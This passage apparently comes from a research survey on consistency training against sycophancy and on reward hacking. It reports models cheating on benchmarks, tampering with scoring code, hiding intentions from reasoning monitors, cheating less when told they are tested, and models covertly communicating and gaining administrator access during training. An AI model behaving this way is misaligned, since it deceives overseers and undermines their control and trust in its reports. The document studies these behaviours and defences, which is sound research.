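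Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model to have similar internal activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, on the two prompts. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) penalise the squared distance between the two sets of activations. They compare activations only on the words after the cue, because training on every position was unstable. ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy about equally well in the models they tested, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

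Each layer of the model has several attention heads, and each head divides its attention among the earlier words. Attention consistency training (AttCT), introduced by Gautam and colleagues, penalises any difference between how each head divides its attention with the cue and without it.

Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) matches how often the model gives the suggested answer. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, sample 128 answers to each version of a question and give each answer to the cued version the reward

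r = −(p − p_ref) × (T − p)

where p is the share of answers that match the cue when the cue is present, p_ref is the share that match it when the cue is absent, and T is 1 if this particular answer matches the cue and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the shares are 40% and 5%. An answer that follows the cue gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other answer gets −0.35 × −0.4 = +0.14, so training makes following the cue rarer.

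RMCT does not constrain the written reasoning, whereas BCT trains the model to reproduce text that never mentions a hint. Imran and colleagues found that models trained with BCT mentioned the hint less often even when the hint had changed their answer. This would make the hint's influence harder to notice when reading the reasoning.

### Why ignoring the cue is enough

If a model ignores the cue, f has the same value with and without it, so the difference d is zero and L is at its minimum. The formula doesn't include the right answer. Suppose users' hints were right 90% of the time and the model on its own was right 45%. Following the hints would double the model's accuracy, but it would raise L.

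Shuffling makes a cue useless in the training data, whereas consistency training pushes a model to ignore a cue even when it is reliable.

### Right and wrong cues on the same questions

The papers that introduced the four methods tested them only with cues that named a wrong answer. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B (about 2 and 8 billion weights) with all four methods on the same data, and also tested them with cues that named the right answer. Both models answered with a letter and no written reasoning. The training data had 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer that was wrong for 974 questions (80%) and right for 239.

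Every method made the trained cue less effective. On new questions that it answered correctly without a cue, Gemma adopted a wrong suggestion 49.0% of the time before training and between 9.1% (RMCT) and 25.7% (AttCT) of the time afterward. For Llama, the rate fell from 55.5% to between 4.2% (RMCT) and 35.0% (BCT). Training helped less against five other kinds of cue, such as a planted earlier answer, and BCT on Llama made no difference on average across the five.

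Some of BCT's effect on Gemma had little to do with cues. Fine-tuning Gemma on its own answers, with no cue in the prompt, produced about two thirds of BCT's reduction in following the trained cue. The same fine-tuning without cues made Llama follow cues more.

To test selectivity, Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong without a cue, both before and after training. They then added a cue naming either the right answer or a different wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model gave the suggested answer, before and after training. The starting figures vary because each row uses a slightly different set of questions.

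| Model and method | Right cue | Wrong cue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62 → 6 | 57 → 5 |
| Gemma, ACT | 66 → 9 | 58 → 4 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66 → 12 | 59 → 8 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61 → 11 | 56 → 4 |
| Llama, BCT | 63 → 24 | 57 → 17 |
| Llama, ACT | 66 → 18 | 57 → 15 |
| Llama, AttCT | 66 → 21 | 56 → 17 |
| Llama, RMCT | 58 → 5 | 56 → 5 |

Right cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The models weren't very selective to begin with, following right cues only 2 to 10 points more often than wrong ones. Training didn't make them noticeably more selective, with the possible exception of RMCT on Gemma, where the few cues that still worked were more often right ones. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but they had predicted that every method would make models follow right cues less, and this happened in every run.

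A fair objection to calling this a failure is that the suggestions in the training data were useless as evidence. They were right 20% of the time, while a random pick from four options would be right about 25% of the time. A model that learned to ignore them therefore learned the right thing about that data. Chua and colleagues deliberately chose their hints at random for this reason. The loss matters only if real users' hints are better than chance, which seems likely whenever the user knows something about the subject.

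Still, BCT can train a model to go against right cues, rather than just leaving them unrewarded. On 144 of the 239 questions with a right cue, Gemma's answer without the cue was wrong, and BCT trained the model to give that same answer with the cue present.

### The effect depends on where the cue stands

Gupta and colleagues also tested the cue in four positions, two before the answer options and two after them, using 400 questions and six wordings. The table shows the percentage by which each method reduced the models' tendency to follow wrong cues. A negative figure means the model followed wrong cues more than before.

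| Model and method | Before the question (as in training) | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95.1 | 88.5 | 40.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemma, ACT | 92.0 | 79.1 | 12.7 | 9.3 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91.2 | 78.4 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92.4 | 91.8 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| Llama, BCT | 72.0 | 45.5 | −15.2 | −20.7 |
| Llama, ACT | 92.5 | 69.8 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
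| Llama, AttCT | 92.0 | 66.5 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Llama, RMCT | 97.3 | 92.3 | 74.7 | 61.5 |

RMCT on Llama depended least on the hint's position. RMCT on Gemma also looks fairly robust, mostly because the model had started answering D to 54% of uncued test questions, and a model that answers D regardless of the hint will appear to resist every hint for another letter. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated its reductions at 18% and 10% when the hint came after the options.

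That preference for D is a new position bias, and RMCT's objective does little to prevent it. RMCT compares the model's cued answers with its current answers without the cue, so a model that always answers D is consistent. Five of the seven learning rates tried for RMCT on Gemma produced a model that gave nearly the same response to everything. The other three methods use the original model's answers as the reference, so a constant answer wouldn't match them.

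A bare hint is also most persuasive late in the prompt, where the training helps least. Before training, Gemma followed wrong cues 49% of the time when they came first and 88% of the time when they came last. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) reports the same pattern in the larger Qwen3.5-27B, on questions that it almost never missed. A note naming a wrong answer caused errors on 10.9% of questions when it came at the end of the system message, which precedes the question, and 21.7% when it came after the options. Adding a false argument to the note reversed the pattern. The error rate was then 67.2% when the note came just before the question and 40.4% when it came after the options, so no single position is the most dangerous for every kind of cue.

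Among cues that Llama originally followed at similar rates, ACT removed 82% of the effect when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after them. The greater strength of late cues therefore doesn't explain why the training works less well on them.

Varying the cue's position during training helps. When Gupta and colleagues spread BCT's training cues over all four positions, the reduction in cue following at the end of the prompt rose from 18% to 93% for Gemma, and Llama went from a 21% increase to a 55% reduction. But Llama's reduction for cues at the start fell from 72% to 38%. Another variant of BCT, which calculated the loss only on the answer, not the question text, reduced Gemma's cue following at the end by 85%, even though every training cue came first. The dependence on position therefore comes partly from how the training is set up.

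### The same attention heads still carry the cue

Earlier work by the same group had found a small circuit of attention heads through which cues affect the answer. Some heads attend to the cue, and others carry much of its effect to the answer. Gupta and colleagues used seven such heads in Gemma and three in Llama to test whether consistency training had removed this route. The test, called activation patching, goes as follows:

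1. Take a question that the model answers correctly without the cue but wrongly with it.
2. Run the model without the cue and record what the circuit's heads produce at the point where the model is about to answer.
3. Run the model with the cue, but replace those heads' output with the recorded values.
4. Check whether the model now gives the correct answer.

Patching these heads corrected 84–91% of the remaining errors in the trained Gemma models, compared with 82% in the original. For Llama, the figures were 60–81% after training and 65% before. Patching random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. If training had removed the circuit, the remaining errors would have had other causes, and patching these heads would have corrected few of them.

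For ACT and AttCT, the main change seems to occur before the circuit. The researchers copied attention weights from the trained models into the original ones, one block of layers at a time. Copying either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced roughly half to three quarters of the improvement, while copying the block after it reproduced at most 8%. Training may reduce how much of the cue reaches the circuit, and the part that still reaches it may have the same effect as before.

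If a model uses the same mechanism to follow right and wrong cues, suppressing that mechanism would weaken its response to both. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that giving in to unsupported pressure and changing an answer for good reasons depend on overlapping neurons and attention heads, though the overlap varies with the model and the task.

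### What judging a cue would involve

The words "I believe the answer is A" are the same whether A is right or wrong, so it may seem unfair to expect a model to tell the difference. But it can use what it knows about the question. Suppose that a user's hints are right 80% of the time, and that wrong hints are spread evenly over the other three options. In the example from the 70% quiz, the model gives A a probability of 0.3, B 0.5, and C and D 0.1 each. If the user suggests A, the figures become:

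- A: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24
- B: 0.5 × 0.067 = 0.033
- C and D: 0.1 × 0.067 = 0.007 each

Option A now has a probability of about 84%, so the model should change its answer. If the model had started with 97% for B and 1% for each of the others, B would still have 87% after the same hint, and the model should keep its answer. Giving every hint less weight can't produce both results as reliably as weighing each hint against what the model knows.

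Gupta and colleagues tried to teach BCT models this rule. In one variant, which they call Bayes-BCT, the target answers came from the calculation above, with an assumed reliability of either 50% or 80%. In another, called gold-gated BCT, they used the answer key. They kept the model's own answer where it was right, replaced it with the right answer where the cue was right, and dropped the remaining questions. The table shows the results for Gemma as falls in cue following, in percentage points, averaged over all four cue positions:

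| Training targets | Wrong cues | Right cues |
|---|---|---|
| Standard BCT | 30.4 | 38.4 |
| Bayes-BCT, 50% reliability | 23.4 | 30.8 |
| Bayes-BCT, 80% reliability | 19.1 | 27.6 |
| Gold-gated BCT | 22.9 | 24.3 |

The researchers had decided beforehand to call a method selective if it reduced the following of right cues by at most half as much as it reduced the following of wrong ones. No method came close to meeting that standard. The new targets mostly made the whole effect smaller, and on Llama neither variant clearly reduced the following of wrong cues.

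These results don't show that such targets can't work. Gold-gated BCT kept only about 690 of Gemma's training questions, according to the published counts, and most of the loss in these runs came from the question text rather than the answer letter. Calculating the loss only on the answer nearly doubled BCT's effect on Gemma, but the researchers didn't combine that change with the new targets.

### Training models to resist and to accept

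Other kinds of training have done better. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two language models debate trivia questions, with several alternative replies at each turn. Each reply's score was one point if it gave the right answer, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternative replies. Persuasion-balanced training uses equal numbers of pairs in which the better reply keeps a right answer and pairs in which it gives up a wrong one.

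They tested the models on new debates where half the arguments pushed a right answer towards a wrong one and half did the opposite. For Llama-3.1-70B, the percentages of right final answers were:

| Training | Should resist | Should accept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Accept only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Resist only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

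Training the model only to resist nearly eliminated its ability to accept a correction. It also didn't improve resistance at this size, since some runs produced a model that refused to answer. In the 8-billion-weight version, resist-only training raised resistance from 27% to 55% but lowered acceptance from 59% to 19%. Balanced training reached about 60% on both.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also used the probabilities that the balanced 8-billion-weight model gave to its current answer and the proposed one to predict whether it would change its answer. These predictions were correct about 96% of the time. How confident each speaker sounded had no significant effect on whether the model changed its answer. This resembles the calculation above, in that the model changes its answer when its own probabilities make the alternative plausible.

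Training on examples of both resisting and following a cue doesn't always teach a model when the cue is right. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to resist bare pressure and to accept testimony from reliable sources. As they gave more weight to accepting testimony, acceptance of reliable sources rose from 0% to 97%, but rejection of a source no better than a coin toss fell from 85% to 0%. The training labels didn't depend on how reliable a source was, so the model learned to defer in general.

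They then made reliability part of the data. Each source stated how often it was right, and the model had to switch to the source's answer only when that figure was higher than its own confidence. This rule follows from the same arithmetic. With two options, confidence *p* and reliability *r*, the model's answer has weight *p*(1 − *r*) and the source's has weight (1 − *p*)*r*, which is larger exactly when *r* is greater than *p*. A source that is right 75% of the time should therefore change an answer held with 70% confidence, but not one held with 80%.

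Training on preferences between better and worse responses raised the share of correct decisions from 64% to 84%, while fine-tuning the model to imitate the better responses gave only 50%. BCT is also a form of imitation, which may help explain why better targets didn't make the model selective, though the tasks are quite different. But the preference-trained model relied on a source's claimed reliability even when a separate audit contradicted it.

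In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on two-option questions where the cue, a claimed majority view, was right half the time. They rewarded right answers and penalised following the majority to a wrong one. On validation questions, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 78.3% with a right cue and from 63.3% to 68.7% with a wrong one, but it rose even more with no cue, from 66.2% to 80.8%. After training, a right cue gave the model no benefit, and a wrong one still lowered its accuracy by 12 points. The model had become better at the questions, so good accuracy with right cues isn't by itself evidence that it had learned when to follow them.

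### From small models and stated hints to order

The main comparison used two fairly small models that answered without reasoning, so its exact figures may not hold for current systems. The conflict between resisting bad advice and accepting good corrections also appears in larger models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared leading commercial models and open-weight ones, some with prompts or internal adjustments designed to reduce sycophancy. Across the open-weight models, sycophancy correlated with useful changes of answer at 0.90. In Ni's tests on Qwen3.5-27B, showing the model its own earlier solution protected right answers from bad advice, but a correct note could then fix only 23% of wrong answers, down from 80%. The results for persuasion-balanced training at 70 billion weights suggest that the conflict can be avoided.

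Unlike stated hints, order cues can't be deleted from a prompt, because a list always has an order. This is a problem for BCT, ACT and AttCT, which all need a version of the prompt without the cue. Chua and colleagues tested whether training on hints would also make a model less sensitive to order. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo which of two responses was better, then swapped the responses and asked again. The model changed its answer 51% of the time before BCT and 49% after, compared with 48% after fine-tuning without hints. They suggest that the training didn't transfer because position adds no text that the model can learn to ignore.

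After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on majority claims, its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 63.0% when the right answer came second and fell from 92.3% to 87.8% when it came first. This halved the gap, but the cause is unclear because any training that rewards right answers will discourage a preference for the first option if the right answer is often second. A model they fine-tuned by imitation scored 73.6% in both positions but still changed about 40% of its choices when the order changed.

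RMCT could deal with order, since its reference can be the average over several versions of a prompt. Suppose a model chooses "Paris" 90%, 70%, 60% and 60% of the time in four orders of the same options. Training would pull all four rates towards their average, 70%. The developer would have to count answers by option, not by letter, because a model that always answered A would be consistent by letter. Imran and colleagues describe training without a cue-free prompt, but they didn't try it on order or test for position bias.

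Even if training a model to ignore order worked, the model would give order less weight everywhere the developer applied the training, including in lists where order is informative. Judging an order cue is also harder than judging a hint. A model can compare a suggested answer with what it has learned about the subject, but the fact that an option comes first is useful only if the model also has information about how the list was made. Yang and Yeung's sources included statements of their own reliability, which answer keys seldom include.

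## Does closing shortcuts stop models from gaming their reward?

Closing the shortcuts a developer knows about makes models game their reward less often, but the tendency can survive and show up elsewhere. Shuffling, filtering and consistency training work on prompts that exist before training starts. When training uses reward, the model generates its own behaviour and the developer only scores it, so the model can exploit a shortcut that was never in the data.

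Language models can find gaps in their reward by trial and error, as the boat that circled a lagoon did. Rogero recounts that OpenAI built a reward model, a network that scores another model's outputs, to encourage a nerdy personality in ChatGPT. Outputs that mentioned goblins and gremlins happened to score higher, so ChatGPT learned to mention them. OpenAI then used such outputs to train newer models, which also began to mention creatures excessively.

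Rewards can also come from a language model that compares two responses. If that judge favours the response in one position, the developer can have it compare them in both orders and average the verdicts. But the model in training still controls the wording, length and tone of its own response, so it can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates.

### How a rare exploit becomes common

Suppose a model attempts coding tasks. In 1% of attempts it uses an exploit that always passes the tests. In the other 99% it works honestly and passes 20% of the time. The developer keeps the attempts that passed and trains the model to imitate them, which is cruder than most reinforcement learning but pushes behaviour in the same direction. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 exploits and 1,980 honest solutions pass, so exploits make up 4.8% of the training examples. If the developer repeats the process and the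 model uses the exploit as often as it appeared in the previous round's examples, that share rises to 20%, then 56%, then 86%.

Each round multiplies the odds of the exploit by the ratio of its pass rate to that of honest work, which here is 1 / 0.2 = 5. An exploit that the model never tries has odds of zero, so it can't spread. On easier tasks, where honest work passes 90% of the time, the odds grow by only 11% per round, and the exploit takes 44 rounds to reach half of all attempts. In practice the model would also get better at honest work, which would slow the exploit further.

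Catching most exploits may not be enough to stop a model from learning them. Suppose a new check catches 90% of exploits, so they now pass 10% of the time. If honest work passes 20% of the time, the odds of the model using the exploit rather than doing honest work halve each round, but on harder tasks, where honest work passes only 5% of the time, they still double. In CoinRun, a few exceptions were enough because going to the coin always earned the reward, whereas honest work on a hard problem doesn't always earn it.

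Some evidence from real training runs suggests that models look for new shortcuts when known ones are closed. Rogero cites a comparison by Alibaba's Qwen Team of a coding model trained with and without a block on one way of cheating. The agents tried to get around the block with other commands. In a more serious case, OpenAI's models spent over two months exploiting an internal software system, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator access. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in July 2026. It removed the access, fixed the flaws and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Fixing the known flaws didn't end the behavior, though without a comparison run we can't say how much of it came from reinforcement.

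### Reasoning training raises the rate

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* tested whether training on reward makes models game tasks unlike the ones they were trained on. The researchers built eight settings in which a model could score highly by doing something its user wouldn't want. In one, a customer-service agent has to share a link to a rating form, and gaming is measured by how much more often it withholds the link from angry customers than from friendly ones. In another, the model must summarise a set of files, one of which is empty. The checking program checks only the format of the answers, so an invented summary passes. A multiple-choice setting includes a hint about which wrong answer the grader will favour. This hint is much like those used in consistency training, except that it concerns the grader's preference rather than the correct answer.

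One study compared four pairs of open models in which developers had made the second model by giving the first one reasoning training. This training was reinforcement learning in three pairs and a mixture of reinforcement learning and training on preferences in the fourth. Gaming was more common in the second model of every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, a difference that makes sense given that the models' reward training included coding problems.

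Part of the increase is probably due to greater ability, since the models without reasoning training sometimes couldn't get far enough in the data-entry task to cheat at it. But gaming rose in seven of the eight settings, so it must have risen in at least one of the two multiple-choice settings, where cheating takes no skill.

Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models in this test gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, though the error bars overlapped for three. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. If models mostly gamed on impulse, we would expect longer reasoning to reduce gaming more consistently.

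Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models as agents on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data or searching logs. Every task had an honest solution, and the prompt didn't mention cheating. A program logged each command and file access, then flagged exploits such as reading answers left in nearby files, inventing intermediate results or altering the code that did the scoring. Checking 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand turned up three false alarms and no missed exploits. The table gives percentages for six of the models:

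| Model | Success | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The two DeepSeek models have the same architecture and pretraining, and the gap between them appeared in all four families of tasks. But R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, while V3's later training was mostly supervised. The gap could therefore exist because reward training added a habit to R1-Zero or because other training suppressed it in V3. For this reason, Thaman describes the result as an association. The four pairs in the other study are better evidence on this question because the second model in each pair was trained from the first.

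### Do abler models game more?

Ability alone doesn't explain the rates in the table. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 succeeded about equally often, yet o3 used exploits in 11.8% of runs and Claude in none.

The wider evidence is mixed. Rogero compares several studies from 2025 and 2026. The software company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more on coding benchmarks, except for GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that can only be passed by cheating, showed the same pattern, except for Claude models. On SpecBench, which uses long coding projects, more capable models gamed the tasks less. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had run on its software tasks.

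Greater ability could make a model game its reward more or less often. A more capable model can find exploits that a weaker one would miss, as in the data-entry task, but it also needs them less because it can more often do the work honestly. Which effect is larger would depend on how hard the tasks are for that model and what else the developer trained it to do. ImpossibleBench removes the second effect because no model can complete its tasks honestly. That may be part of why its results differ from SpecBench's, although the two also differ in many other ways.

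Cheating also makes ability harder to measure. Cursor had another model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Opus had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. METR didn't consider its results for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measure of the model's ability.

### Hardening the environment

Hardening means changing an environment so that exploits fail or are unavailable. Thaman randomised intermediate results, verified each step, protected the scoring code and restricted which files the agent could read. Averaged over all models, these changes together cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative reduction of 87.7%, while the success rate went from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. The most effective single change, protecting the boundary between the agent and the scoring, reduced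 exploits by 41.5%. The unhardened environment was a fair baseline because it copied common practice in public benchmarks.

This is a good result for anyone who runs or tests agents, but it reveals less about the models, because Thaman hardened the tests and didn't retrain anything. Reading certain files counted as an exploit, so removing those files made that exploit impossible, whatever the model was inclined to do. Shuffling the options in a test has the same limitation. It stops a model from scoring well by choosing A, but it doesn't change the model's preference for A.

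The harder tasks in the table are a better test of the tendency to exploit. They offered the same exploits as the standard tasks, but solving them honestly took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 (from 0% to 1.2%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (from 0% to 1.8%). Neither of those two increases is statistically significant on its own, but a rise in all 13 models is very unlikely to be due to chance.

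Exploits also became more common when an agent had to complete several tasks in a row, with a sharp rise at chains of five. The fifth task was the first that the grader checked against data the agent couldn't see. Thaman suggests that agents are more likely to take shortcuts when they can't verify their own work. Longer chains also give an agent more chances to cheat at least once, but that alone would produce a gradual rise. If Thaman is right, hidden checks, a standard way to close loopholes, can keep exploits from earning reward while making agents more likely to try them.

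### Telling the model not to cheat

Forbidding cheating in the prompt is easier than closing shortcuts, but METR found in 2025 that it did very little. Rogero reports that a model gamed one task in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 80% after METR asked it not to cheat. When METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended, it gamed the task in 95% of runs.

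Later results are better. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises under three prompts. With no instruction about cheating, 37.1% of passes involved it, and counting only honest passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. A strict prompt that listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more under one of the instructions than without it. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test's infrastructure.

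*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found that prompts prohibiting the specific exploit in each setting brought gaming close to zero in a sales task but had much less effect in the coding tasks. The researchers expect such prompts to be less effective in real use, because developers seldom know every exploit in advance.

In the data-entry task, giving models an alternative to completing impossible tasks, such as permission to skip an item or stop, reduced gaming to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. Some gaming may therefore come from a model having no acceptable way to report failure, and a developer can fix that without finding the exploit.

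### How low are the rates now?

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker with a reward-hacking benchmark covering 20 models. The benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

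These differences are far too large to be noise, and some are between models from the same company. Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 14.1%, more than three times that of Opus 5.5. Developers can evidently reduce gaming a great deal from one version to the next, although the figures don't show how.

The benchmark uses a broad definition, which according to Faisal includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, which many people would call carelessness rather than gaming. The rates therefore can't be compared directly with Thaman's, which count only exploits aimed at the evaluation.

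An average over 25 scenarios can also hide cheating that is concentrated in a few of them. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. The figures are also imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

Any measurement of cheating also depends on how cheating is defined and how much of it is detected. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. It uses a language model to read each run and label violations. Because this monitor may miss some, AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

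### Does a low rate mean the tendency is gone?

How often a model cheats can change a lot with its circumstances. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time in one test environment, compared with its average of 4.1% on Gray Swan's scenarios. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt said that the test was measuring the model's behaviour.

That drop has at least two possible explanations. The model may cheat less when it expects somebody to notice, in which case tests that look like tests will underestimate how much it cheats in ordinary use. Or the sentence may have made clear that cheating was unwanted. Kouremetis's strict prompt produced a drop of similar size, but it also warned of consequences, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right. A prompt that forbids cheating without hinting that anyone will check would help to separate the two. Under either explanation, the model could more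 often have done the task without cheating.

Reading a model's written reasoning can catch only some of the cases where it suspects it is being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found that models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test. The researchers treat this as a lower bound on how often models suspect one, since a model can do so without writing it down and most developers reveal only part of the reasoning.

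Testing an agent alone can also miss a tendency to cheat that other agents' behaviour brings out. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents from six frontier models worked on tasks with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Some agents rarely cheated when working alone, but 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted also cheated.

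Most agents copied a cheat from the record even when it was labelled as rejected. That is much harder to defend than copying an accepted cheat, which may just be following local custom. An accepted submission is evidence about what the task's owner wants, just as worked examples in a prompt are evidence about the answer key. The habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where agents cheated 70% of the time if they had previously seen an accepted cheat and 32% of the time if their earlier record had been empty too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Testing one agent at a time would mostly have shown a rate close to 2%.

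### Learning what the grader wants

Whether closing shortcuts works depends largely on whether a model has learned a particular exploit or the more general aim of scoring well, which researchers call reward-seeking. If it has learned one exploit, making that exploit fail removes the reward for it, and further training should weaken the habit. But on the repaired task, the best way to score is to do the task as intended, so a reward-seeking model does that and earns the same reward as a model that aims to do the task well.

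This is another case of underspecification. If every known gap is closed, the two models behave identically throughout training, so the reward can't favour one over the other. They would behave differently only when a new gap appeared, or when the model predicted that the grader would reward something other than what the user wanted.

Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, studied that second case in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). They fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's o3 to hold certain beliefs about what users and developers prefer and what the grading algorithm rewards, then looked at what the model did when these conflicted.

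Suppose two copies of a model both believe that users want short answers, but the first believes that the grader prefers short answers and the second believes that it prefers long ones. If the model serves users, both copies will write short answers. If the second copy writes long answers, its belief about the grader must have caused the difference, because the copies are otherwise identical.

According to Rogero's summary, o3 strongly favoured the grading algorithm over human instructions, and did so increasingly as training went on. The experiment is more direct evidence of reward-seeking than a count of exploits, because it varies what the model believes about the grader. However, it covers only one model, from 2025, and fine-tuning a belief into a model may make that belief more prominent than it would be in normal use. If the result holds more widely, closing gaps one at a time would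 not address the main problem.

### Penalising what the model writes

Thaman found that, among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploit episodes included an explicit rationale, which usually presented the exploit as a sensible way to save time. Developers could penalise such reasoning during training.

OpenAI found in 2025 that a model trained against a monitor that reads its reasoning can learn to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat, as Rogero notes. Someone who relied on reading that reasoning could then think the model was cheating less when it had only stopped mentioning it.

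This happens because a model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by taking it silently, and training rewards both. Suppose an open exploit and a silent one both pass the tests, but the penalty halves the reward for the open one. In the simple scheme above, the odds of a silent exploit relative to an open one would then double every round.

Imran and colleagues saw a milder version of this in consistency training with BCT. Written reasoning is more likely to stay useful for monitoring if the developer leaves it out of the reward. Even then, by Thaman's figures, a monitor that depends on an explicit rationale would miss about 28% of exploits.

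### Changing the prompt instead of the reward

Another approach is to assume the reward will have gaps and try to change what the model learns from exploiting them. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that gaming the reward is allowed. The model then learns to game the reward when it has permission, which is less harmful than learning to do so against its instructions.

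Anthropic tested this after finding that models that learned to game their reward in training also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Rogero describes inoculation prompting as more successful, but adds that nobody understands well why it works. He also notes that later research has found gaps in it and that the researchers recommend it only as one of several defences.

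Recontextualization takes the idea a step further by using two different prompts. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*. It works like this:

1. Give the model a task with a prompt that discourages the unwanted behaviour, such as "write a general solution, and don't tailor it to the tests".
2. Score the response with the usual reward, gaps included.
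3. Replace the prompt with one that permits the behaviour, such as "tailoring the solution to the tests is fine".
4. Adjust the weights as if the model had written its response to the second prompt.

The first prompt makes exploits rarer, so the faulty reward reinforces fewer of them. If a model would tailor its code to the tests 20% of the time under a neutral prompt and 2% under the discouraging one, the discouraging prompt would leave a tenth as many exploits to reward. The swap then teaches the model to behave well even when the prompt permits exploits. When an exploit does earn a reward, the model learns it as a response to a prompt that allowed it.

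Azarbal and colleagues report that the method kept models from learning four kinds of gaming: putting an evaluation metric ahead of the quality of a chat response, tailoring code to incorrect tests, lying to users and becoming sycophantic. It did so without fixing the faulty rewards. Unlike hardening and shuffling, it doesn't require the developer to find the particular gap, only to know roughly what kind of misbehaviour to discourage. But it can only work if the model responds to being discouraged, so the models that cheated more after Kouremetis told them not to would be poor candidates. The method may also make a model less obedient, because the model practises doing something other than what its prompt invites.

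### Correct answers can pass on the habit

Even a reward with no gaps may not stop a model from gaming. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner trained a model only on honest solutions, yet the training made it game the tests more. They used coding problems in which one test was wrong, so a model could pass every test only by tailoring its code to the faulty one.

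They first gave the model these problems with an instruction that encouraged it to exploit the tests. They then threw out every solution that did so, removed the instruction from the prompts, and trained the model on the remaining examples. Judged by the answers alone, this training data was perfect. Yet the trained model exploited the tests more often than before, even on problems of the same kind as those in training.

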